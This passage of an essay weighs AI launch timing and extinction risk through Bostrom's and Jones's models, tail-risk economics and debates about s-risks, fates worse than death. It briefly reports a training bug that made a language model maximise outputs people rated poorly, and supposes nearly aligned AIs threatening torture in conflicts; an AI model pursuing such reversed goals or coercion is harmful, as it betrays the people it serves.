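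Bostrom expects research to go fastest just after someone has built a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for a year, and then more slowly. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years. His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", that is, to build the system quickly and then be ready to pause before deploying it widely.

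### Failure always means death

In all of these versions, people either get their long lives or die. The full sum for an immediate launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 + x × 0, and the second term disappears because death is worth zero. If we wait and the launch then fails, people keep the years they lived in the meantime and get nothing more. Since the quality weights are positive, no life can score below zero, and death is the worst outcome the model can represent. The risk-averse version would need a new utility function to include a worse one, because a negative number raised to the power of 0.74 has no real value.

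The surgery analogy also leaves out outcomes worse than death. An operation can leave a patient paralysed or in constant pain, and some patients would rather die than live like that. So a patient who knows only the chance of dying in surgery doesn't know enough to decide whether to have the operation.

Bostrom considers that people might survive a misaligned AI, but he counts this as a reason to tolerate more risk. His x is the probability of extinction, and a misaligned superintelligence wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, so the highest tolerable probability of misalignment could be above 97%. He thinks it is "plausibly as high as 100%" under his assumptions.

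This works only if the survivors do well. Suppose that superintelligence is certain to be misaligned and has a 50% chance of leaving everyone alive. If the survivors get 1,400 good years, launching is worth 700 years on average, far more than the 40 we would expect without it. If they live out their ordinary 40 years, launching is worth only 20, and we should refuse. And if they spend 1,400 years wishing they were dead, a higher chance of survival makes the launch worse.

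### Adding a fourth outcome

It is easy to add such an outcome to the now-or-never version. The extension that follows is not in Bostrom's paper, and its inputs are illustrative rather than estimates. Let y be the probability that people survive for L years at a quality of −k. If k = 1, each of these years is as bad as an ordinary year is good, so a person would go through one only in return for at least one extra ordinary year. If k = 10, they would want at least ten. (Health economists also give negative values to some states of health.) Launching now raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

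(1 − x − y) × 1,400 − y × k × L > 40.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, which is far below Bostrom's limit. The condition becomes

y < 1,220 / (1,400 + k × L).

| How bad each year is (k) | How long it lasts (L) | Highest tolerable probability (y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 years | about 44% |
| 10 | 1,400 years | about 8% |
| 1,000 | 1,400 years | about 0.09% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 years | about 0.12% |

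If an outcome worse than death might last a million years, a 1 in 500 chance of it makes the launch a bad bet, even though the launch would be worth a 97% chance of extinction in the model without this outcome. Someone who quotes 97% as the risk a rational person should accept assumes that y is zero or that nothing is worse than death.

The calculation doesn't establish how likely the fourth outcome is. If that outcome would last a million years, a person who puts its probability at one in a million should still launch unless each year of it would be more than 1,200 times as bad as a year of ordinary life is good. Less extreme outcomes also make little difference. A 1% chance of 1,400 years at k = 10 lowers the highest acceptable risk of extinction from 97% to 86%. A person can therefore take some fates worse than death fully into account and still accept far higher risks than most people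 would.

The 0.12% figure is also low largely because the misery lasts a million years and the good life only 1,400. Technology that can keep people alive for a million years against their will could presumably do the same for people who enjoy living. If the good life also lasts a million years, the highest tolerable y at k = 1 goes back up to 45%. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative and mentions that people might live vastly longer by uploading their minds and keeping backup copies. Someone defending a very low limit has to argue that the worst lives could be much more intense than the best ones or last much longer.

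Discounting matters even more. At 3% a year, a million years of misery count as only about 33 years, and the highest tolerable y at k = 1 rises from 0.12% to about 17%, even if the good life still lasts only 1,400 years. Discounting led to more caution about extinction in the model, but it leads to far less caution about very long suffering. Anyone who relies on the 17% has to defend something close to the claim that torture would hurt less if it happened in a thousand years, which is hard to believe, even though many people discount their own distant pleasures.

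Refusing to launch may also carry a risk of outcomes worse than death. A dictatorship could torture people without superintelligence, and Bostrom worries that enforcing a pause might push the world toward totalitarianism. If so, y should be how much launching raises the chance of such an outcome, and it could be negative for someone who expects superintelligence to protect us from tyrants.

A fourth outcome also changes how long we should wait. Suppose the risk of failure starts at 20%, research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and all years count equally. If every failure means death, we should launch after eight months, when the risk has fallen to about 19%. If one failure in ten instead leads to 1,400 years at k = 10, a failure is twice as bad on average, and we should wait just over seven years, until the risk has fallen to about 9%.

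Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best launch date forward, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait. But people trapped in the fourth outcome would be the worst off of all, and giving them extra weight would favor delay.

### Are fates worse than death too arcane?

A commenter on LessWrong made this objection without the algebra. They wrote that Bostrom compares ordinary life, very long life and death, but leaves out the possibility that AI makes things "much worse than just killing everyone". In their example, powerful people who align superintelligence with their own wishes could hold everyone else in servitude forever. The commenter considers such outcomes typical of cases where alignment almost works.

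Others questioned how likely this is. One pointed out that there is no economic reason to keep human slaves when machines do everything better, which leaves only sadism and the wish to dominate as motives. Another imagined a god-emperor who gives everyone eternal luxury but brainwashes them into being grateful for it, which he thought would arguably still be much better than a world with death and suffering. A third replied that if a few people had absolute power over the rest, some of them would be sadists. By the logic of the footnote, the model treats a 0.1% chance for everyone the same as a certainty for one person in a thousand, so y could be 0.1% even if nearly all the rulers were kind.

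Another commenter suggested that Bostrom had left out s-risks on purpose, as "arcane" considerations. This is a guess, but Bostrom does limit the paper to what he calls mundane considerations, meaning secular ones that most educated people would understand and not find outlandish. His open-ended list of arcane considerations includes theology, aliens, infinite ethics, the idea that we live in a simulation, anthropics (reasoning from the fact that one exists as an observer), decision theories that aren't based on cause and effect, bargains between superintelligences, digital minds that matter morally, "and whatnot".

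The guess is right about many s-risks. Digital minds are on the list, so a future with enormous numbers of suffering programs would be arcane. The person-affecting view would exclude those programs anyway, since they don't exist yet. But the list doesn't mention the suffering of people alive today, and that suffering doesn't fit the definition of arcane either, since everyone understands slavery and torture. As another commenter put it, fates worse than death "occur every day", and the ability to cure all disease and ageing implies the ability to do far worse to people than anyone can now. If immortality through nanomedicine is mundane, imprisonment by the same means seems mundane too.

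The paper therefore clearly treats death as the worst outcome, but we can't tell whether Bostrom does so out of conviction. He may have left out worse outcomes because he thinks they are too unlikely to matter, because he wanted a simple model, or because he would include them in the "and whatnot". Leaving them out also doesn't follow from the person-affecting view, which counts existing people's agony as fully as their pleasure. One commenter who defends person-affecting views and gives suffering particular weight thought that the poor state of civilisation made launching AI even less appealing, whereas it might tempt other people to gamble.

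### Does Bostrom accept the gamble?

Bostrom says he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that it is "the one I would all-things-considered endorse". He thinks it may form part of a more plausible view, or have some votes in a "moral parliament", where representatives of rival ethical theories bargain over what a person who is unsure about ethics should do. He argues that if ethics is complicated, it makes sense to work out what each part implies separately. So the 97% and the waiting times don't show how much risk he himself would accept.

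Häggström calls the passage in which Bostrom restricts himself to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". If readers object that the conclusions are reckless, he writes, Bostrom can answer that he was only calculating what one perspective implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for which perspective he publishes now and which he leaves for a future that may never come. On LessWrong, the researcher Jan Kulveit expected people to quote the paper to support a vague feeling that faster is better, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. The abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes, does mention the person-affecting stance, but not that death is the worst outcome in the models.

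The criticism seems fair as applied to Bostrom's presentation. He writes that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own, but he also states unconditionally that surgery is the appropriate analogy. The criticism is less convincing as an objection to doing the calculation, because many people defend AI by pointing to the lives it could save, and it is useful to know what follows from their view.

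The results change quickly if people care even a little about future generations. A commenter reprogrammed the timing model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy to benefit them. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, these people would wait 11 years instead of eight months. The longer wait lowers their life expectancy from 1,120 to 1,008 years and cuts the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

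Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but mostly ignores their preferences. Many people want humanity to continue after they die, but Bostrom's section on caring about others covers only people alive today. Bostrom argues there that the effects roughly cancel out, because old people who would wait for their grandchildren's sake offset young people who would hurry for their grandparents' sake. Häggström suspects, without offering data, that if you asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in order to live to 1,000, they wouldn't say 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would find the question absurd.

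Häggström's last complaint is that Bostrom writes nothing about consent. A heart patient, like Musk's rocket passenger, risks only their own life. Häggström wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though not of everyone, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom partly answers this in his comments on LessWrong, where he says that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that we can study the trade-offs to inform the choice, whoever ought to make it. But if the purpose is to inform the patient, the calculation should include the fourth outcome and an estimate of how likely it is.

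## Economic models of growth against extinction

Bostrom's model mainly measures years of life. Economists more often start from consumption, the goods and services a person uses in a year, and ask how much danger a richer future is worth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises economic growth from 2% a year to 10% but may kill everyone. He finds that the acceptable risk is above one in three under some assumptions and below one in fifty under others. Much of the difference comes from how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer.

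### What a richer life is worth

Jones gives each year of life the utility

u(c) = ū + c<sup>1−γ</sup> / (1 − γ),

where c is consumption and γ, the measure of risk aversion that Bostrom also uses, sets how sharply the curve bends. With a higher γ, an extra dollar adds less to the utility of someone who is already comfortable. (At γ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and economists use u(c) = ū + log c instead.) Death has a utility of zero. The constant ū has to be there because the other term is negative when γ is above 1, so without it everybody would be better off dead.

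Jones finds ū from the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one whole life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Typical American values are about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per remaining year of life, or about six times an average annual consumption of $40,000. If we measure consumption in units of today's average, so that c = 1 now, then u(now) = 6 for any γ.

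Suppose that launching the AI kills everyone with probability δ and otherwise makes people richer. The launch is worth (1 − δ) × u(after) + δ × 0, and staying as we are is worth u(now), so launching is better if

δ < 1 − u(now) / u(after).

Bostrom's formula has the same shape, with years of life in place of utility.

If consumption rose 55-fold, roughly the gap between the United States and the world's poorest countries, log utility would rise from 6 to 10, because the natural logarithm of 55 is about 4. The highest acceptable risk of extinction would then be 40%. With γ = 2, the utility function becomes 7 − 1/c, so the same rise in consumption increases utility from 6 to only 6.98, and the highest acceptable risk is 14%. With γ = 3, it is just under 8%. Consumption growth beyond that hardly raises these limits, since even infinite consumption gives a utility of only 7 when γ = 2. Log utility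 has no upper bound, so someone with log utility should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, a conclusion that Jones finds unappealing.

The one-in-three figure comes from a version in which people choose how long to run the AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and adds a 1% risk of extinction. Another year is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, when the expected loss from the added risk equals the gain from the added consumption. The ratio starts at six. With log utility, it reaches ten only when people are 55 times richer, after 40 years and a total risk of 33%. With γ = 2, it reaches ten when they are 57% richer, after four and a half years and a total risk of 4%. With γ = 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

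Even with log utility, the amount of risk worth accepting depends heavily on the assumed annual risk. If each year of use carries a 2% risk instead of 1%, people should switch the AI off immediately, whichever of these utility curves they have. Jones says that both annual risks are "completely made up", so the one-in-three figure is an illustration rather than an economist's estimate of the risk we ought to accept.

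*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) puts the range of γ in macroeconomics and finance at 1.5 to 4, which would make log utility (γ = 1) unusually tolerant of risk. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a talk to business leaders, Jones (2025) wondered whether entrepreneurs are just not very risk averse. If he is right, some of the people building AI may have considered extinction and still accept more risk than their critics, because extra wealth loses value more slowly for them. In this model, poorer people should also accept more risk than rich people, since they gain more from each extra dollar. It is therefore somewhat surprising that billionaires argue for taking the gamble, unless they expect to gain something other than money.

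### Living longer as well as richer

Jones's second model compares the futures with and without AI over time. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, growth is either 10% a year or infinite (an immediate "singularity"), and mortality either stays the same or halves, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The extinction risk occurs once, when AI is launched. Jones discounts future utility at 1% a year after allowing for births. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking.

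| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halves | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

We can check the middle row by converting utility into years of today's consumption. For γ = 2, the future without AI is worth 325 years per person. Growth of 10% raises that to about 342, and infinite consumption raises it to 350. The first limit is therefore 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. If mortality also halves, the future with 10% growth is worth about 458 years, and the limit rises to 29%.

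Longer life makes such a difference because the ceiling on utility doesn't limit its value. Apart from discounting, a second century of comfortable life is worth nearly as much as the first, whereas a second fortune adds very little. Jones says that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". In his talk, he said that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV and that we lack the time to enjoy what we already have.

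He also tries a much lower discount rate, which gives distant generations more weight. If AI brings infinite consumption but no change in mortality, the limit for γ = 2 falls from 7% to 3%, because there is more future to lose. If mortality halves as well, the limit rises to 91%. Concern for future people, usually a reason for caution, raises the limit here because all later generations live longer too and, since Jones holds the birth rate fixed, the population grows faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

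The 91% comes from a choice between launching now and never launching. If ordinary medicine or a safer AI would halve mortality a few decades later, distant generations would lose almost nothing by waiting, and anyone who weighs them heavily should wait. Jones lists delay and safety research among the things he leaves out. Tom Houlden (2024) extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, he found that a pause is best for some parameter values.

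### Paying to reduce the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks how much we should pay to make it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head in the United States (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next two decades, spreading the payment over that time comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%, though Jones admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

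The multiplication assumes that money can remove the whole risk. In the full model, Jones starts with a 1% risk of extinction over ten years and supposes that no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

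Jones then ran 10 million simulations with other values, including starting risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. These figures assume that people give no weight to future generations. If people care about just one future generation as large as the present one, the average rises to 18.4%.

In a third of the runs, the best amount to spend was nothing. Roughly, the first dollar is worth spending only if

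ξ × T × W > 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is what removing that risk is worth, in years of GDP. Jones's main case gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If safety spending worked a fifth as well as he supposes, the product would be 0.6 and we should spend nothing. He has no data on how well such spending works, and this seems to me the weakest part of the case for spending several per cent of GDP.

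The case for spending a smaller sum is stronger. In his talk, Jones said spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of American GDP, is easy to justify, and asked whether we are "massively underinvesting".

The same economist can defend both a 25% risk of extinction and a safety budget larger than most countries' military spending because he puts a high value on life compared with consumption. On that valuation, people who are already well off should give up a lot of consumption to protect their lives. They should also accept a risk of death for a much longer life, but hardly any for more consumption.

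It can make sense both to accept a risk from AI and to pay to reduce it. Suppose γ = 2, AI would bring 10% growth and halve mortality, and the launch carries a 10% risk of extinction. Launching is worth 0.9 × 458, or about 412 years of today's consumption, against 325 for never launching, so we should accept the gamble. Lowering the risk from 10% to 9% would be worth another four and a half years of consumption per person, so we should also pay a great deal to improve the odds. People who say they accept a 10% risk from AI but wouldn't pay anything to reduce it therefore need to explain why, perhaps by arguing that the money would achieve nothing.

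### Utility with no lower limit

When γ is above 1, Jones's utility curve is bounded above but not below. With γ = 2, utility reaches zero when consumption falls to about $5,700 a year, a seventh of today's American average, and then drops without limit as consumption approaches zero. Billions of people live on less than that and want to stay alive, so the curve is unreliable at such low levels. The lack of a lower bound causes no problem in *The A.I. Dilemma*, where the survivors only get richer, but it matters a great deal in a model where they might become very poor.

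Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed what can happen, in a result he called the "dismal theorem". The argument runs as follows, with γ again for the bend of the curve:

1. Set today's consumption at 1, and let C be consumption about two centuries from now. An extra unit of consumption then is worth C<sup>−γ</sup>. With γ = 2, it is worth 100 times as much as today if consumption has fallen to a tenth, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth.
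2. Suppose that the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that we know how wide the curve is. Terrible outcomes become improbable faster than they become worse, so the average value of the extra unit is finite.
3. In reality we have to estimate the width from limited data, which contain few disasters or none. We therefore have to average over many possible bell curves, some of them very wide. The result is a Student's t distribution, which has "fat tails": the probability of an extreme outcome shrinks only as a power of its distance from the centre.
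4. Now multiply the value by the probability. Say the power is 10. As the logarithm of C goes from −10 to −100, the probability density falls by a factor of about ten billion, but the value of an extra unit rises by a factor of about 10<sup>78</sup>. The average is infinite, and so is the expected loss of utility. More data would raise the power, but any finite power loses in the end.

Taken literally, this means society should give up almost everything it has for the slightest protection against the catastrophe, which Weitzman doesn't recommend. He concludes that economists can't safely ignore improbable disasters just because their probabilities are uncertain, since that uncertainty makes the tail of the distribution fatter.

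Thin-tailed and fat-tailed distributions can give similar chances of moderate outcomes but very different chances of extreme ones. Pindyck compares two distributions for global warming in which the chance of warming above 4.5°C is about 10%. The chance of warming above 20°C is 0.0045% with the thin tail and 1.7% with the fat one, nearly 400 times as high.

Weitzman wrote about climate change, but he included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other disasters that might be comparable. The third step applies to superintelligence at least as well, because there are no earlier cases from which to estimate how badly it could go. However, the theorem doesn't imply that we should refuse AI. Weitzman asks how we should compare the fat tail of climate change with those of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering. A world without advanced AI also has wars and pandemics,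 and if both choices have an infinite expected loss, we can't rank them by expected loss.

### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. It requires both that utility fall without limit as consumption approaches zero and that the tail be so fat that the probabilities of worse outcomes shrink too slowly to offset the growing loss of utility.

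He attacks the first condition with an example. Suppose we could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, we should pay whether the chance of a collision is one in ten billion or one in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic and would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so. (Infinite disutility also breaks the continuity axiom.)

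To test the second condition, he looked at falls in output per head over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per head fell by more than half in 1.1% of cases, mostly because of wars and commodity prices. The tail was fat, but he estimated that γ would have to be at least 4 to make the expected value infinite, which is higher than economists normally observe. This is useful evidence about economic disasters, but rather weak evidence about extinction. People survived in all of those countries, and most could trade with neighbours or receive aid, which wouldn't be possible if the whole world collapsed.

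Nordhaus also notes that the theorem does not include policy. If we cannot prevent the very worst outcomes, they should not affect our choices, however bad they are. For AI, the relevant tail risk is therefore the part that a decision to build, delay or regulate would change.

Pindyck objects to the infinity more directly. He argues that zero consumption usually means death, so an extra unit of consumption near zero should be very valuable, perhaps worth a statistical life or a large multiple of one, but not infinitely valuable. With any such cap, the expected loss is finite even if the tail is fat. In some of his examples, a thin-tailed distribution then justifies more spending than a fat-tailed one, because it gives more probability to moderately bad outcomes. He adds that we can't spend without limit on each danger separately, because if twelve possible catastrophes each seemed to justify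 spending 10% of GDP, we would need 120% of GDP.

### Where to put the bottom

Weitzman had already put a floor into his own model. He assumes that people die if consumption falls below a starvation level, gives death a utility of zero, and sets the starvation level to match the value of a life. He notes that Jones had used essentially the same function in earlier work with Robert Hall. Weitzman would use a much larger value for civilisation as a whole than for one life, though he concedes that nobody knows how large.

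The choice has drastic effects. Let λ be the value of civilisation per person, as a multiple of a year's consumption, and p the probability of a catastrophe that ends all life. With γ = 2, the share of consumption that people should give up to remove the danger is

pλ / (1 + pλ).

In Weitzman's example, p is 0.5% and λ is 1,000, which gives an answer of 83%. If λ is 100, about the ordinary value of a statistical life, the same formula gives 33%. If λ is 10,000, it gives 98%. The probability p is the same in all three cases, so the answers differ only because of λ, the assumed distance between our present lives and the bottom of the scale.

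Weitzman's main answer to his critics, in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), is that the infinity is easy to remove, but the result then depends on how it is removed. Pindyck's own fat-tailed example supports this. If we cap the value of an extra unit of consumption once people have lost about nine-tenths of what they have, its average value is 13 times today's. If the cap applies only once they are down to a hundredth, the average is 63 times today's value, and at a thousandth it is about 300 times. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, reached a fairly similar position, finding no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

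A model of poverty can reasonably treat death as the worst outcome, because people who have nothing to eat die, and their losses stop there. That reasoning fails if a machine or a dictator keeps people alive against their will. Jones's scale allows negative numbers, but extinction is the worst outcome he includes.

Adding a worse one takes a single extra term. Let y be the chance of a future that is k times as bad as the good AI future is good. In Jones's second model, launching is then worthwhile if

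δ + (1 + k) × y < δ*,

where δ* is the limit from the table. Take γ = 2 and 10% growth with no change in mortality, so that δ* is 4.9%. If k = 10, a 0.45% chance of the terrible future uses up the entire allowance, even with no risk of extinction at all. If k = 100, a chance of 0.05% is enough. A high γ makes these limits tight because it caps how good the good future can be, and nothing in the model caps how bad the bad one is.

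If AI would also halve mortality, δ* is 29%, so people could accept far more risk. With a 10% risk of extinction and k = 10, they could accept up to a 1.7% chance of the terrible future.

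## Why readers who know about s-risks often do not prioritise them

Neither Bostrom nor Jones includes a future worse than extinction. Even people who have read about s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) for years rarely make them their priority. Dawn Drescher, who ranks s-risks from AI above every other problem, asked why in *Why are we so complacent about AI hell*, posted on LessWrong and on the EA Forum (a site for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money). She offered some possible reasons and asked readers to vote on them or add their own.

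We can learn from the replies which reasons exist, but not how common they are. Few people answered, they were self-selected, and nearly all already knew the concept. Drescher also asked why other people don't care about s-risks, so many of the answers are guesses about what others think, and she wrote a good number of them herself. Even strong support for "too sad" would have shown only that readers found it a plausible explanation of their colleagues' attitudes.

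Votes on related posts are also hard to interpret. On LessWrong's topic page *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a 2021 post titled "A fate worse than death?" has −25 points, while one about making AIs less spiteful has 118. Readers may have disliked the first post's argument, its quality or its subject. One commenter on Drescher's post complained that EA Forum readers increasingly downvote things just because they disagree with them.

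### Too unpleasant to think about

Drescher suggests that people may ignore s-risks because suffering is too draining to think about. One respondent, who has a deep psychological trauma related to pain, confirmed this from experience, writing of s-risks that "The fear is what keeps me away". They know that they are neglecting s-risks, called this a flaw, and guessed that a few alignment researchers have the same one.

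*How likely is it that AI will torture us until the end* makes a similar claim about people in general, that the brain plays down or ignores torture because the thought is too uncomfortable. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, a LessWrong post of October 2025, assumes instead that pain commands attention in ways death cannot, and proposes asking AI leaders for their "P(suffering)" as well as their p(doom). If most people reacted like the frightened respondent, that campaign would backfire.

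Drescher doubts that sadness is a major reason people don't prioritise s-risks, because s-risk researchers spend their days writing papers and game-theory simulations, which makes it easy to block out the suffering. That may reassure someone who is thinking of joining them, but people who can't bear to read about s-risks will not take up the research.

People can also neglect s-risks without any distress. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) criticises discussions of the future for often centring on extinction and utopia. Chace's button, which offers only those two possibilities, is an example.

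### No fate worse than death

One respondent wrote that there is "NO fate worse than death", and that a single death is worse than trillions of people suffering horribly for trillions of years. This seems to be a real conviction, because they also find assisted suicide for a patient in pain abhorrent, unless the patient is going to be frozen in the hope of later revival. They consider a hell that keeps everyone alive better than extinction, so they should like the gamble on AI more if some of the risk of extinction turned out to be a risk of hell.

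Drescher called this a very rare preference, but her own is unusual too. She would gladly give up any stretch of life in which illness took away more than about 5% of full health. By that standard, a fairly mild illness is worse than death for as long as it lasts, and most people with one would presumably disagree.

She also knows of someone who would "cook in a lava lake" if it meant continuing to exist. (She first said "forever", but later admitted that this was her extrapolation.) Another reader asked whether this person expects to go on preferring the lava to death once they are in it, or to regret the choice bitterly. Drescher thought the person expects to go on preferring it. This is a good question for anyone who claims that nothing is worse than death, because if they expect to regret the choice, they would be condemning a later self who disagrees with them.

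The respondent who believes that nothing is worse than death also objected to talk of s-risks for a second reason. If the idea spreads that some suffering is worse than death, a powerful person might decide to wipe out humanity to spare it from an AI dystopia. Drescher replied that people who want power for themselves are far more common. Whoever is right, the objection is a reason to be careful about discussing s-risks in public, and someone could accept it while privately thinking that s-risks are much worse than extinction.

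### Only somewhat worse than extinction

Another respondent called s-risks "only a bit worse than death" for themselves, and perhaps twice as bad as human extinction in terms of how they would like the universe to be. Drescher asked whether they would shorten their life by three hours to avoid one hour of the worst pain they had ever felt. They said they mostly would not, though they would rather die than live in unbroken agony. For this person, then, some fates are worse than death, but an hour of their worst pain is less than three times as bad as an ordinary hour is good. In the extended version of Bostrom's model, with a 10% risk of extinction and 1,400 years of suffering at three times the intensity of ordinary good life, launching is worthwhile up to a 22% chance of that suffering. This comparison is weak because the worst pain someone has felt may be much milder than the worst an AI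 could cause.

Drescher would accept one second of extreme suffering only for about ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300 million, though she admits that the ratio changes greatly when she varies the scenario. Another respondent also thinks suffering counts for more than happiness, but might take a gamble with a 10% chance of an extreme dystopia and a 90% chance of an extreme utopia. Someone who takes that gamble considers the dystopia at most nine times as bad as the utopia is good, both measured from the present. So although both people have thought about hell, their ratios differ by a factor of more than 30 million. The respondent argues that we tend to compare hell with life as it is now, whereas a superintelligence could redesign our minds to enjoy life far more.

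People also differ in whose suffering they count. One answer in the EA Forum version of *Why are we so complacent about AI hell* was that extinction may move people more because it would happen to them, while the worst s-risks will probably affect artificial minds.

### Is an s-risk a million times worse?

Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), a talk to effective altruists, describes s-risks as worse than extinction in scope, because they threaten all sentient life, and in severity, because they create suffering as well as destroying what is valuable. A LessWrong reader who came across it concluded that everyone should focus on s-risks, because an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less likely.

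If an s-risk is M times as bad as extinction and N times less likely, it contributes M/N times as much to the expected loss. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% and the chance of an s-risk is one in 10,000. Then N is 1,000, and if M is a million, the s-risk contributes a thousand times as much. The reader admitted that they had ignored s-risks because they were much less likely than extinction. They still believed s-risks were less likely, but saw that this didn't make it safe to ignore them. I find this the most convincing case of neglect in either discussion, because the reader knew the concept and wasn't afraid of it, but had never multiplied the probability of an s-risk by its severity.

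The reader argued for a huge M because agony is easy to produce, while a good human life needs many things at once, such as freedom, friendship and an escape from boredom. Someone objected that this makes a good life harder to achieve but no less valuable once achieved.

Another commenter agreed that anyone who puts M at a million should worry mostly about s-risks, but rejected the million. They guessed that s-risks are about 100 times less likely than extinction and that the available ways of preventing them are perhaps ten times less effective. On those guesses, M has to exceed 1,000 before s-risks come first. They also saw a good chance, above 25%, that good experiences can be produced as efficiently as bad ones. This possibility matters enormously, as a simplified example shows:

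1. Set the badness of the s-risk at 1,000,000.
2. With a probability of 75%, joy can never match agony, and the good future that extinction would destroy is worth only 1.
3. With a probability of 25%, joy can match agony, and the good future is worth 1,000,000.
4. The expected loss from extinction is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1,000,000, or about 250,000, so the s-risk is only four times as bad.

We could instead average the ratios, a million in the first case and one in the second, which gives about 750,000. The commenter argues that we should compare the two expected losses, not average the ratios. This is right if we are unsure how much joy future minds could feel, since the suffering is then equally bad in both cases. If we are instead unsure about ethics, the two cases have no common unit. We could then just as well set the loss from extinction to 1 in both, which again gives 750,000.

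The commenter also challenged the intuition behind large values of M. Animals cling to life even when their lives contain terrible pain. People who focus on suffering tend to dismiss this instinct as a product of evolution, but our dread of agony is also a product of evolution, so that is no reason to trust one instinct over the other.

### How likely are s-risks?

One respondent thought the most common reason people don't work on s-risks is that they think s-risks are unlikely. Very few of the goals an AI might have would lead to astronomical suffering. Very few would lead to a wonderful future either, but powerful people are trying to bring that about, and hardly anyone is trying to cause astronomical suffering.

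The main counterargument is that an attempt to build a benevolent AI might go slightly wrong. If an AI has a detailed concept of happiness, a small error might be enough to make it pursue the opposite, whereas an AI that cares only about paperclips has no interest in our feelings. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* cites a harmless precedent from OpenAI, where engineers tried to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as many of them as possible. The engineers could correct that mistake, which might not be possible with a superintelligence.

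Drescher puts the chance of an s-risk between now and shortly after the arrival of superintelligence at 0.1% to 10%. She thinks there is a 90% chance that several powerful AIs will emerge rather than one, and that s-risks are perhaps 1% to 10% as likely as that. Multiplying these gives 0.9% to 9%, which is close to her range except at the lower end. She reasons that a single coordination failure between AIs can start a war, but she calls the 10% a "wild guess".

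A reader pointed out that threatening torture only works against an AI that cares about the victims, so nobody can blackmail a paperclip maximiser with it. Drescher agreed that she had nearly aligned AIs in mind. Unless her 1% to 10% already allows for this, she should multiply again by the chance that the AIs in conflict care about people. If that chance is one in ten, her upper figure drops from 9% to 0.9%. Another respondent thought that a well-designed AI would refuse on principle to give in to threats, so nobody would have a reason to make them. Drescher argues against this kind of optimism that clever people have often blundered into disaster because a bluff got out of control.

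Drescher says that if we ignore probabilities, work on s-risks beats other work on existential risk by a factor of 10<sup>12</sup>, so a tenfold cut in the odds of an s-risk would hardly change her priorities. But for the respondent who considers an s-risk twice as bad as extinction, extinction is the larger expected loss if it is more than twice as likely.

Specialists also disagree about how likely s-risks are. Sotala and Gloor argued in 2017 that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in both severity and probability. DiGiovanni writes that the worst s-risks "seem much less likely" than extinction, and acknowledges that there is no direct empirical evidence for them. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since not every s-risk is worse than extinction. In its problem profile *S-risks*, the career guide 80,000 Hours guesses that the likelihood is very low, but it counts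 only outcomes worse than extinction. It also estimates that fewer than 50 people work on s-risks, so little research supports anyone's figure.

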